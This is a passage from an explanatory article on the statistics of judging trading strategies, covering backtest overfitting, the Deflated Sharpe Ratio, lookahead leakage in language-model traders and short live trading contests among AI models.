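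The method of Kosowski and colleagues erred in the opposite direction. It resamples each fund separately, so it loses some of the correlation between funds. When no fund had any skill, a test at the 5% level still found skill 8.5% to 23.2% of the time, depending on which part of the ranking it used. Harvey and Liu repaired the Fama-French method by requiring longer fund records, such as 60 months, or by discarding implausible t-statistics from the simulations. With these repairs, the evidence of outperformance after fees fell between the two earlier results.

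Their simulations also test the league-table arithmetic on real fund returns. When all 186 funds had five years of data and none had skill, the highest t-statistic averaged 2.78, close to the 2.7 expected from the bell-curve calculation. When some funds had short histories, it averaged 3.06.

Researchers also disagree about how many funds have any alpha, positive or negative. In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) estimated how many significant results luck would produce and concluded that 75.4% of US stock funds between 1975 and 2006 had zero alpha after costs. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou responded in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* with simulations in which this method wrongly classed 65% of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% a year as having none. They attribute the errors to the low signal-to-noise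 ratio of fund returns.

The choice of method matters less for the average fund. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) applied both bootstraps to British stock funds and found that the average manager failed to outperform after fees under either. Before fees, 95% of managers did no better than luck under the bootstrap of Kosowski and colleagues, and none did better than luck under that of Fama and French. Researchers still dispute how many of the best few per cent have skill, if any.

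## Why a long backtest is not a simple substitute

A developer who cannot wait six years for a live test can simulate the model on past prices instead. Twenty years of prices would give Model A an expected t-statistic of about 4.5. Such a backtest can run in an afternoon, so nearly every developer starts with one. But a backtest is weaker evidence than a live record of the same length, and adding more years does not fix this. The developer has usually tried many versions and kept the best, the model may have been trained on information from the test period, and the market may have changed since the early years of the record.

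### Keeping the best of many tries

Even a simple trend-following rule that compares a short and a long average of past prices has at least five settings: the lengths of the two averages, the thresholds for entering and leaving a trade, and the loss at which to close the trade (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, 2014). Over thousands of securities, this makes billions of possible backtests. If none of these rules had any skill, about one in twenty would still pass a 5% significance test. Scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built an online tool that demonstrates the effect by generating random returns, then searching for the best days of the month to hold the imaginary security or bet against it. After a few hundred attempts, it finds a rule that is highly profitable on those random returns.

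The winner of such a search is lucky for the same reason as the winner of a contest among useless models. Anyone can count the entrants in a contest, but usually only the developer knows how many versions they tried before the one presented. Bailey and colleagues write that published backtests almost never include this number.

*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) describes a system that automatically records every strategy it tests. A language model, GPT-4.1, designs the strategies by choosing from a fixed menu of indicators and rules. The search used data on 453 large US stocks from 2017 to 2021, with 2022 to 2025 held back for a final check. The simulation deducted commissions, spreads and the cost of moving the price. GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies, 99 of them valid, and a few reference strategies brought the recorded total to 102. The best strategy bet against recent price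 moves, using trading volume as a second signal. Its Sharpe ratio from 2017 to 2021 was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts.

To judge the 1.69, Gencay used the Deflated Sharpe Ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014) introduced in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*. It is the Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio with a particular benchmark, namely the ratio that luck alone would be expected to give the best of N tries:

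SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios of all the tries, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a share p of a bell curve falls below, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The expression in square brackets approximates the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 2.5 for 102 tries. Multiplying by √V scales this to the spread of the actual Sharpe ratios.

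For Gencay's search the threshold was 1.21, which implies that the Sharpe ratios of the strategies tried had a standard deviation of about 0.48. Over five years, the ratios of unrelated strategies with no skill would have a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the spread was close to what luck would produce. The best strategy's ratio exceeded the threshold by 0.48, about 1.07 standard errors. Its Deflated Sharpe Ratio was therefore 0.86, below the usual cutoff of 0.95.

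Over the four held-out years, the strategy's ratio fell by 1.51 to 0.18. It gained 4.7% in total, while equal holdings of the stocks gained 40.8%. Bad luck in those four years is unlikely to explain the whole fall, which is more than twice the standard error of the difference between a five-year and a four-year ratio (about 0.67).

Gencay repeated the search with another model, Claude Sonnet 5. Its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 in the design years and −0.33 afterwards. Five shorter searches by GPT-4.1, with 18 tries each, all ended with strategies that trade on sudden jumps in volatility. These made money in the held-out years, with ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, compared with 0.60 for holding the stocks, but their Deflated Sharpe Ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29. They may have a real edge, but four years of data are too few to tell, because detecting a true ratio of 0.65 with 80%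 power takes about fifteen years.

### What each extra try costs

A developer who tests only one strategy, chosen in advance, doesn't need to correct for the luck that comes from picking the best of several. Gencay therefore sets the threshold to zero for one try, which makes the Deflated Sharpe Ratio equal to the ordinary Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio. The table applies the formula to five years of normally distributed returns, with the same spread of results as in Gencay's search.

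| Strategies tried | Best annual ratio expected from luck | Measured ratio needed for a score of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 1.49 |
| 102 | 1.21 | 1.95 |
| 1,000 | 1.55 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 1.84 | 2.58 |

A strategy with a ratio of 1.69 would have scored above 99.9% if it had been the only one tried. The threshold rises quickly over the first hundred tries and slowly after that, so a developer who has already tried a thousand variants raises it only slightly by trying another thousand.

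The penalty cuts Model A's chance of reaching a score of 95% in a five-year backtest from about 72% if it is the only candidate to about 3% if it is one of 100 unrelated variants. The backtest would have to cover about 23 years to restore the 72% chance. In another paper, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of trying no more than 45 variations on five years of daily data. By the formula, the best of 45 useless variations would have an expected ratio of about 1, the same as Model A's true ratio.

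The lower bar is fair only if the developer fixed the hypothesis without knowing the results. Someone who proposes today to test momentum on the last thirty years already knows that momentum made money for much of that time. A hypothesis fixed in advance can also be wrong. Gencay entered a signal specified before any results were available, and its ratio was 0.34 over ten design years and −0.15 over the next nine.

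The number of tries is hard to count. Rules that look back 100 and 101 days are nearly the same, so counting them as two tries makes the threshold too high. A developer who starts from a published strategy also inherits an unknown number of other people's failed attempts, and leaving those out makes the threshold too low. Harvey (2013) proposed a different correction, a "haircut" that lowers a reported Sharpe ratio according to the number of tests behind it, but this also depends on an accurate count.

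### Whether the winner stays ahead

Bailey and colleagues define the *probability of backtest overfitting* as the chance that the best strategy on one part of the data ranks below the median on the rest. If picking the backtest winner does no better than picking at random, this probability is about one half.

Gencay cut the design years into 16 blocks. A computer takes eight blocks, finds the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on them, and checks how that strategy ranks on the other eight. It repeats this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from the 16. The share of cases in which the chosen strategy ranks in the bottom half on the other eight blocks is an estimate of how likely the selection is to be overfitted. The method needs only the returns of every strategy tried, and it uses each block for choosing in some cases and for checking in others.

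A simple hold-out, which reserves the last few years for a single check, is more common, but Bailey and colleagues list several objections to it. Researchers usually know how markets behaved in the reserved years, and that knowledge may unintentionally influence their designs. A short hold-out is too noisy to prove much, while a long one keeps the most recent data, which are often the most relevant, out of the model's design. Bailey and colleagues also cite advice not to use a hold-out with fewer than 1,000 observations, or about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. A hold-out also doesn't account for how many models researchers tried.

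In a second experiment, Gencay's agent searched 39 exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares, covering stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies. The probability of backtest overfitting was 0.80. As this high value suggested, the best strategy did poorly on new data, and its ratio fell from 0.37 in the design years to −0.23 in the nine held-out years. In the search with 102 tries, the probability was only 0.01, but the winner's performance still collapsed. Most of the other strategies in that search lost money, so the winner stayed ahead of them while earning almost nothing. The measure compares strategies with one another, so a low value does not mean that the best one is profitable.

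### Answers from the future

Correcting for the number of tries does not correct for leakage. Gencay demonstrated this with a strategy that was deliberately given the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design years and 51.5 in the held-out years, and it passed every statistical test, with a Deflated Sharpe Ratio of 1.00. The tests measure whether luck could explain a record, and this record was due to leakage. Holding back data does not help either, because the strategy also used the next day's return in the held-out years.

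A small leak can do more harm than a large one, because nobody would believe a Sharpe ratio of 35. Suppose a model with no skill has memorized the outcome of one bet in twenty and is right on half of the rest. It will be right 52.5% of the time, which under Grinold's law gives a Sharpe ratio of 5 at 10,000 independent bets a year.

A language model can pick up the outcomes of past events from its training text, which includes news and commentary written afterward. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) tested this in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* with Llama-3.3-70B, whose training text ends in December 2023. They gave the model only a company's name, ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. For July 29, 2020, the day after the photography company Kodak announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, the model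 gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Kodak's shares had risen by as much as 318% that day.

Gao and colleagues call the combined probability of "up" and "down" the lookahead propensity. It was well above zero for the years covered by the training text and dropped almost to zero in 2024. They had the model forecast next-day returns from headlines. Before the cutoff, a one-step improvement in its rating of the news was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. The effect was about a third stronger when the lookahead propensity was one standard deviation higher. This extra strength disappeared in 2024, as expected if it came from memory. The model's recall without any headline also predicted returns before the cutoff, with a t-statistic of 3.53.

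In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 2,000 questions about market history from January 2022 to June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day. Average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on the effects of news events, with partial credit for near misses. They also changed the news, prices and indicators that five trading agents received at important moments. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' decisions stayed the same. This suggests that the agents relied partly on memory, although a changed input does not always call for a different trade.

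The study's best-known result compares the five agents' trading before and after the training cutoff. All five ran on GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023, and traded stocks from the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. The market rose by similar amounts in the two periods, 13.8% in the second and third quarters of 2021 and 13.4% in the second half of 2024, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

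These falls are weaker evidence than they look. The standard error of a six-month Sharpe ratio is about 1.4, and that of the difference between two such periods is about 2. Five agents that run on the same model and trade the same stocks also share much of their luck. The study also promotes its own remedy, a system in which the language model writes trading code instead of picking the trades itself.

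In any before-and-after comparison, outdated knowledge can also look like leakage. Language models know more about the months just before their cutoff than about the distant past, and what they know goes out of date afterwards. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, call this *recency* and prove that a backtest alone cannot separate it from leakage. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes all came after the models' cutoffs, so none of the models could have read the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, the pattern that auditors treat as a sign of leakage. GPT-4o may have traded worse in late 2024 partly because its knowledge of companies was a year old.

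Zhang and Stadie suggest checking for leakage against an outside reference. One option is to look for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised answers stop at once. Another is to run a second model with an earlier cutoff on the same questions. A decline shared by both models comes from recency, and any extra decline in the first model is leakage. Using these methods, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that the simple comparison would have flagged. Their evidence comes from forecasting questions, though, and trading agents may behave differently.

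### Testing only after the cutoff

The cleanest way to avoid leakage is to test only on dates after the model's training text ends. *TradingMoE* (2026) tested a language-model trading system in paper trading from April to June 2026, using a model released in March. The test was free of leakage, but three months is too short to prove a modest edge. Each time a developer moves to a newer model, the clean period starts over.

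An older model gives a longer clean period, but the developer must then assume that the newer model would behave similarly. *TradingMoE* also repeated its test on 2025 cryptocurrency prices with Qwen2.5-7B, which came out in September 2024 and so had a full clean year. It found only a modest difference from the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

Some researchers instruct the model to ignore anything that happened after a given date, which requires the model to know when events happened. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked models to put familiar events in order and found that fully correct answers became much rarer as the lists got longer. However, GPT-5 made no mistakes when it spent more effort on reasoning. Even a model that knows the right order may use what it remembers, and Gao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such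 instructions failed to stop models from recalling past prices.

### Hiding names and dates

Another approach is to remove the clues that trigger memory. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study by Tsinghua University and the AI company Stepfun, replaced the names of stocks in China's CSI 300 index with labels such as "asset_0006" and dates with day numbers. The agents could look up prices, volumes and indicators calculated from them, but not news. To test whether this worked, the researchers asked ten leading models to identify the stock and date behind 200 samples. The best model included the right stock among five guesses 10.2% of the time, and none got both the stock and the approximate date right more than 1.5% of the time.

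Hiding the names changed how the agents explained their trades. With names visible, Stepfun's own model, Step-3.5-Flash, justified buying the distiller Kweichow Moutai by calling it a "liquor leader", although its data contained only prices and volumes. With names hidden, its explanations referred only to returns, volatility and rankings. In a separate check, one model declined to trade in all 25 cases when the names were hidden, although the numbers were the same.

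The main test ran ten language models on the disguised data from January 2024 to April 10, 2026, when the index gained 36.9%. Five of the ten beat the index, and total returns ranged from a loss of 24% to a gain of 85%. The researchers then split each agent's return into three parts. The first came from the general movement of the stocks, the second from style, such as a preference for volatile stocks or recent winners, and the last, the *selection alpha*, from the choice of particular stocks. A few results show how much the picture changed:

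| Agent | Total return | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | −14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | −43.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −77.8% |

Nine of the ten agents had a negative selection alpha, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, was at about zero. If the stock-specific part of an agent's return had a volatility of 10% a year, luck alone would move its selection alpha by about 15 percentage points over this period. Six agents fall within that range, so the ranking among them means little. The other four are far below it, and they also traded the most.

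Hiding the names did not lower returns for Step-3.5-Flash, the only model tested both ways. Its median return over a set of shorter tests was −2.1% with names visible and −1.8% with them hidden. The other nine models ran only on the disguised data, so the study doesn't show how much memory would have helped them. Hiding names also removes legitimate knowledge, such as what a company makes, so the results may understate what a model can do with full information.

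In another check on a system that trades disguised stocks, *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) randomly shuffled the system's scores among the stocks. The average correlation between scores and returns fell from 0.015 to almost zero. The paper takes this as a sign of a genuine signal, but shuffling would also destroy a signal that came from memory. The check therefore shows only that the scores contained some information, not where it came from.

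### Models that have read only the past

The most thorough remedy is to train a separate model for each period. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained a pair of models for every year from 1999 to 2024, using only text published up to that year. They checked for leaks by prompting the models in one of the two series for the winners of presidential elections, and no model gave the name of a first-time president before the election. A follow-up, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), extended the approach to models that can follow instructions and checked them the same way.

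He and colleagues then used the models to trade on news from January 2008 to July 2023. Each model turned the day's headlines into numbers, which a statistical formula fitted to earlier months converted into return forecasts. A long-short portfolio traded on these forecasts every day. The annual Sharpe ratio was 4.80 with ChronoBERT, their best series, and 4.90 with Llama 3.1, a far larger model trained on text up to the end of 2023. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that leakage was modest in this use.

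This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that memory mattered a good deal when they asked a model directly whether news was good or bad for a stock. In the test by He and colleagues, the language model only converted text into numbers and made no forecast itself, which leaves less room for remembered outcomes. Llama is also better at interpreting text than ChronoBERT, so it might have earned more even without leakage. Leakage therefore depends heavily on how a system uses its language model, and a developer has to check each system separately.

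These special models have their own drawbacks. ChronoBERT has 149 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the version of Llama 3.1 in the test has about 8 billion. Good text from before 2000 is scarce, so He and colleagues had to train the earliest ChronoBERT on the same 7 billion words and word fragments more than 70 times. A developer who wants to trade with a leading model in 2026 cannot get a version of it trained only on text through 2015.

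### Edges that fade

Even a clean backtest describes only the past. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tracked 97 signals that academic studies had found to predict stock returns. Portfolios built on these signals earned 26% less after the original study's sample period than during it, and 58% less after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on how much of the decline came from researchers finding patterns by luck. They estimate that investors trading on the published papers reduced returns by the other 32 percentage points.

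If Model A's edge shrank by 58% and its volatility stayed the same, its Sharpe ratio would fall from 1.0 to 0.42, below Model B's. A live test with 80% power would then take about 35 years instead of six.

A longer backtest can make this problem worse. Suppose a strategy had a true ratio of 1.0 for ten years and has had no edge in the ten years since. Its ratio over the full twenty years would be about 0.5, with a t-statistic of about 2.2, so the developer would have statistically significant evidence of an edge that no longer exists.

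Gencay's own trading system for gold shows how hard it is to tell whether a strategy has stopped working. Gencay entered its weekly trend-following rules as a single hypothesis fixed in advance. The system gained 34% from 2007 to 2016, then lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, while the price of gold more than tripled. It was often out of the market or betting against gold during the rise. The rules may have stopped working, or they may only suit markets without a long boom. They may also never have worked, since a ratio of 0.33 over the first ten years has a t-statistic of only about 1.

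### Published strategies over two decades

A *market regime* is a period in which prices behave in a broadly similar way, such as a long rise or a crash. A short test may fall entirely within one regime, and its result may not hold in the next. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* The original studies of language-model traders mostly covered less than two years and a handful of stocks, and one covered three months and three stocks. Many of the stocks in these studies were famous ones, such as Tesla and Amazon, that researchers already knew had done well.

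Li, Kim and colleagues built FINSABER, a testing framework that covers 2004 to 2024 and more than 100 stocks. It picks stocks from lists of S&P 500 members at the time, including some that later left the stock market. This avoids *survivorship bias*, the error of testing only on companies that survived. The table gives Sharpe ratios for FinMem, the language-model agent with a layered memory, and for holding the same stocks.

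| Test | FinMem | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2022 to April 2023, as published | 2.68 | −0.34 |
| The same dates, re-run with GPT-4o-mini | 0.93 | −0.34 |
| The same dates, re-run with GPT-4o | 0.40 | −0.34 |
| Tesla, full available history to January 2024 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Netflix, October 2022 to April 2023, as published | 2.02 | 1.33 |
| Netflix, full available history to January 2024 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
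| 91 randomly chosen stocks, 2004 to 2024 | −0.25 | 0.32 |

The published ratio of 2.68 is high, but its t-statistic is only about 1.9 because it covers just six months. It also changed a lot when Li, Kim and colleagues re-ran the agent on the same dates. Over the longer test, FinMem's lead on Tesla disappeared, and on random stocks it did much worse than holding them. FinAgent, another published system, had a ratio of 0.09 on the random stocks. Both did worse than buy and hold by a statistically significant margin, and neither had a significant alpha after adjusting for market exposure.

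The two agents were too cautious when markets rose and took too much risk when markets fell. The re-test did not remove leakage, and the underlying models' training data probably covered much of the period. That should have helped the agents, which makes their poor results more convincing.

A developer who worries about old regimes can use only recent data, but then the record is short again. Gencay's test on 39 exchange-traded funds included a momentum strategy, which holds funds that have been rising and otherwise keeps cash. Momentum is among the best-documented patterns in finance, and this version gained 55% over the nine held-out years. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.49, with a t-statistic of about 1.5 and an interval from −0.13 to 1.24, so the test could not rule out a true ratio of zero. A strategy that chose its positions at random gained 23% over the same years. If the momentum strategy's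 true ratio is 0.49, almost the same as Model B's, it would need about 26 years of new data for 80% power.

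## What live trading tests of AI models have shown

Live trading avoids leakage because nobody knows the prices in advance. Since 2025 several groups have tested language models this way, all for short periods. The research firm Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models traded real money. *When Agents Trade* covers the first two months of a contest called Agent Market Arena, and *LiveTradeBench* covers a similar period in 2025. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested four chatbots on Spanish stocks for ten months. They work for Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, which published the paper but does not necessarily share its views. Barton and colleagues recorded two groups of agents set up by members of the public, DX Terminal Pro and DXAP.

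| Test | Dates | Assets | Money | Traders | Standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena | October 18 to November 3, 2025 | 6 cryptocurrencies | Real, $10,000 each | 6 models | 4.6 |
| Agent Market Arena | August 1 to September 30, 2025 | 2 stocks, 2 cryptocurrencies | Simulated | 4 agent designs, 5 models | 2.4 |
| LiveTradeBench | August 18 to October 24, 2025 | 15 US stocks, 10 prediction markets | Simulated | 21 models | 2.2 |
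| Spanish stocks | April 2025 to January 2026 | 35 stocks | Simulated | 4 chatbots, 3 kinds of prompt | 1.1 |
| DX Terminal Pro | February 26 to March 18, 2026 | 12 cryptocurrencies | Real | 3,505 accounts, 1 model | 4.2 |
| DXAP | June 8 to August 15, 2026 | About 100 futures contracts | Mostly simulated, $10,000 each | 500 to 599 agents | 2.3 |

The last column uses Lo's formula without its small volatility term. A measured Sharpe ratio has to be nearly 5 after two months, or more than 9 after Alpha Arena's 17 days, to be clearly above zero.

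### Contests that luck could decide

According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model in Alpha Arena could bet on six popular cryptocurrencies rising or falling, and could then hold or close its positions. The models traded on Hyperliquid, an exchange for perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

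| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

These differences are large in dollars, but the accounts were also extremely volatile. According to ForkLog, DeepSeek was at one point up more than $13,000 on its starting $10,000. It would have more than doubled its money if the contest had ended then, but it finished with a profit of $489.

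A rough calculation shows how far luck could move such an account. In the late summer of 2025, Ether's volatility was about 72% a year, based on the figures in *When Agents Trade*. Suppose a trader with no skill holds a position in Ether worth five times the account's value and adjusts it every day to keep that ratio. The account's volatility is then 360% a year, or 78% over 17 days. It would typically finish 26% down, and about two times in three it would finish between a loss of 66% and a gain of 61%. All six results fall inside that range. With a position three times the account's value, they would still all lie within two standard deviations.

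The number of models that lost money is also weak evidence. If each model had an even chance of losing, at least four of the six would lose about a third of the time. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* stressed that only the two Chinese models made money, and put GPT-5's loss at more than 62%. A random ranking would put those two Chinese models on top one time in fifteen, and a reader looking for patterns among the six models could have found many others.

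*LiveTradeBench* tested more models in calmer markets. Each day, each of the 21 models divided a simulated account among 15 large US stocks and cash, with no short selling. GPT-4.1 did best, with a return of 6.25% and a Sharpe ratio of 2.64. The lowest ratio was 0.60, for a version of Qwen3. Even the highest ratio is only about 1.2 standard errors above zero.

The models held similar stocks, so the gaps between their ratios are more informative than the ratios themselves. If every pair of accounts had a correlation of 0.9, luck alone would give the 21 ratios a standard deviation of about 0.71. The actual standard deviation was 0.63, no more than would be expected from 21 equally good models. At that correlation, the best and worst ratios would have to be about 3.6 apart to pass Pav's test for the entries of a league table, and they were 2.04 apart. That gap would pass only if the correlation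 were above about 0.97.

The same 21 models also bet on ten yes-or-no questions on Polymarket, a prediction market, and 17 lost money. GPT-4.1, the winner in stocks, lost 34%. The models' results in the two markets had almost no correlation, which *LiveTradeBench* interprets as a sign that each market needs its own strategy. Noisy results would also show almost no correlation, even if some models were better at both.

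The same problem affects the benchmark's best-known finding, that high scores on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers, do not lead to better trading. The rank correlation between the two was 0.05 in stocks and −0.38 on Polymarket. With 21 models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.22, so neither figure clearly differs from zero. If general ability does help in trading, 50 days of returns would probably be too few to show it.

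### Ratios made by a single asset or a single day

Agent Market Arena ran four agent designs on each of five language models. Once a day, each agent chose to buy, sell or hold one of four assets: Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin or Ether. *When Agents Trade*, the paper on this test, concludes that agents "consistently outperform simple buy & hold strategies".

No agent earned more on Tesla than the 46.9% return from simply holding the shares. The best agent, InvestorAgent running on GPT-4.1, returned 40.8%. Its Sharpe ratio of 6.47 was slightly higher than the 6.00 for holding, but if the two records had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the 0.47 difference would be 1.1, more than twice the difference itself. The same agent's Sharpe ratios were 0.98 on BioMarin, 0.41 on Ether and −0.90 on Bitcoin.

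Of the 80 combinations of design, model and asset, only three had a ratio more than two standard errors from zero, and luck alone would produce about four if the results were unrelated. The three were all on Tesla, and one of them was −5.38. Tesla's shares had two very good months, so any agent that mostly held them looks skilled. The shares' own ratio of 6.00 was also more than two standard errors above zero, but nobody would expect it to stay that high.

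*When Agents Trade* also highlights DeepFundAgent, which keeps a memory of its earlier trades. It presents the agent's Sharpe ratio of 2.45 on Bitcoin as evidence that such memory helps an agent adapt. The ratio appears to come from a single day. An account with one profitable day and 41 days of no gain or loss has an annual Sharpe ratio of √(252 ÷ 42), or 2.45, whatever the size of the profit. The agent's other figures fit this exactly: a gain of 0.44% in two months, annual volatility of 1.08%, and no losses. Cash earning 4% annual interest would have gained more over the same period.

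Another conclusion is that an agent's design matters more than its language model. But one of the four designs, HedgeFundAgent, had identical results with all five models in every market, down to the last decimal, including a 29.15% loss on Tesla and a 39.66% gain on Ether. Xu and colleagues list this among the contest's limitations. It suggests that the language model had no effect on that design's trades, which would make models look less important in any average that includes it. In another design, TradeAgent, changing the model moved the return on Tesla from −38.7% to +21.9%.

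### Ten months of Spanish stocks

The longest of these tests has the strongest results for AI. On the first trading day of each month, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score all 35 stocks in the Ibex 35, Spain's main index. The portfolio was long the five stocks with the highest scores and short the five with the lowest.

The researchers used three kinds of prompt. In the naive prompt, they asked the chatbot which stocks would beat the market. The structured prompt specified twelve measures and how to weight them. In the third kind, a person checked each score from the structured prompt and made the chatbot correct its mistakes, such as arithmetic errors and out-of-date figures.

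The average return above the index was 0.35% a month with naive prompts, 2.24% with structured prompts and 3.04% with human supervision. The paper reports monthly information ratios of 0.06, 0.58 and 0.68, or about 0.2, 2.0 and 2.4 when annualized. The annualized ratios have a standard error of 1.1, so the result with naive prompts was indistinguishable from zero, the result with structured prompts came close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the result with human supervision just passed it.

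Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk report stronger significance than this for some chatbots. But their t-statistics use a correction for serial correlation meant for long records, and their record covers only ten months. With ten observations, an uncorrected t-statistic has to exceed about 2.26 to be significant at the 5% level.

| Chatbot and prompt | Annual information ratio | Reported t-statistic | Plain t-statistic |
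|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, structured | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Perplexity, structured | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Gemini, supervised | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Perplexity, supervised | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT, supervised | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek, supervised | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Only Gemini's two results pass the uncorrected test. The study tested twelve combinations of chatbot and prompt, and a strict correction for that many tests would raise the threshold to about 3.8, which none of the results reaches.

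The paper also mentions no trading costs. Replacing all the holdings every month at 0.1% a trade would cost about 0.4% a month, more than the naive prompts' gain. The index is a poor benchmark for a portfolio with equal purchases and short sales. Such a portfolio has little exposure to the market, so subtracting the index's return amounts to a bet against the index. Finally, the supervised conversations could continue after the first trading day, when the positions were meant to start. The chatbots had instructions to use only earlier information, but a reviewer could have seen some of the month's prices.

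The annual ratios for naive and supervised prompts differ by 2.2, which is about 1.4 standard errors if the portfolios' returns were uncorrelated and about 2 if their correlation was 0.5. This is a reasonable hint that guidance helps. The evidence for ranking the chatbots is weaker. Averaged over the prompts, their annual ratios range from 1.0 for ChatGPT to 2.2 for Gemini, a gap of about one standard error. The paper nevertheless names Perplexity the strongest overall.

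Performance improved in the second half of the test, which Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk attribute partly to newer versions of the chatbots. Each half lasted five months, so its ratio has a standard error of about 1.5. They acknowledge that ten monthly observations call for caution and say they do not seek "definitive performance estimates".

### Losses that stand out from the noise

The two fleets that Barton and colleagues recorded mostly lost money. In DX Terminal Pro, owners deposited real Ether, and agents running on one model, Qwen3-235B, traded twelve memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that people buy mainly to speculate. The median account finished with 49% of its starting value, and 16% of accounts made a profit. Each swap cost 2.3%, so buying a coin and selling it again lost about 4.5% even if its price didn't change. Owners still withdrew 92% of the Ether they had deposited, so some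 accounts must have done far better than the median.

The 3,505 accounts are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent accounts would be. The agents were copies of one model trading twelve coins for three weeks, so they made only a few independent bets. On March 1, 1,544 of them bought the same coin within an hour, and the agents' holdings became more alike as the test went on.

DXAP's agents traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. From June 8 to July 26, 2026, they lost $217,000 in total at a common fee rate. Without fees they would have lost $148,000, so fees made up about a third of the loss.

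Barton and colleagues also compared the agents with human traders who had similar amounts of money on the same exchange. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their trades and the humans on 50%. If the agents' 353 trades were independent, the standard error would be 2.7 percentage points and the gap would be decisive. But trades opened on the same day are affected by the same market moves, and Barton and colleagues estimate that ignoring this makes margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors.

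The evidence about position sizes is much stronger. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how volatile the market was when the agent opened them. The market was nearly six times as volatile for the most volatile group as for the calmest, yet the agents' median leverage was exactly five in every group. Leverage of five means borrowing to hold a position five times as large as the money behind it.

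An exchange liquidates, or closes, a leveraged position when losses have used up nearly all the money the trader put up for it. This happened to 0.7% of positions in the calmest group, where the median return was −0.11%, and to 4.3% in the most volatile group, where the median was −0.98%.

Only 205 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of gross losses. Agents that followed a momentum strategy and whose owners had set trading frequency to the maximum held about 11% of all positions but 128 of the liquidated ones. None of the 411 momentum positions with lower frequency settings was liquidated. These were paper accounts, and a real exchange would have closed losing positions sooner.

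Position size is easier to judge than skill because an observer can read each agent's leverage directly from its orders, without inferring it from profits. Large positions also predictably hurt an account, even without a bad forecast. An account that loses half its value and then gains 50% ends up at 75% of where it started, and the shortfall grows with the square of the volatility. For this reason, the imaginary Ether account would typically lose 26% in 17 days even though its average return is zero.

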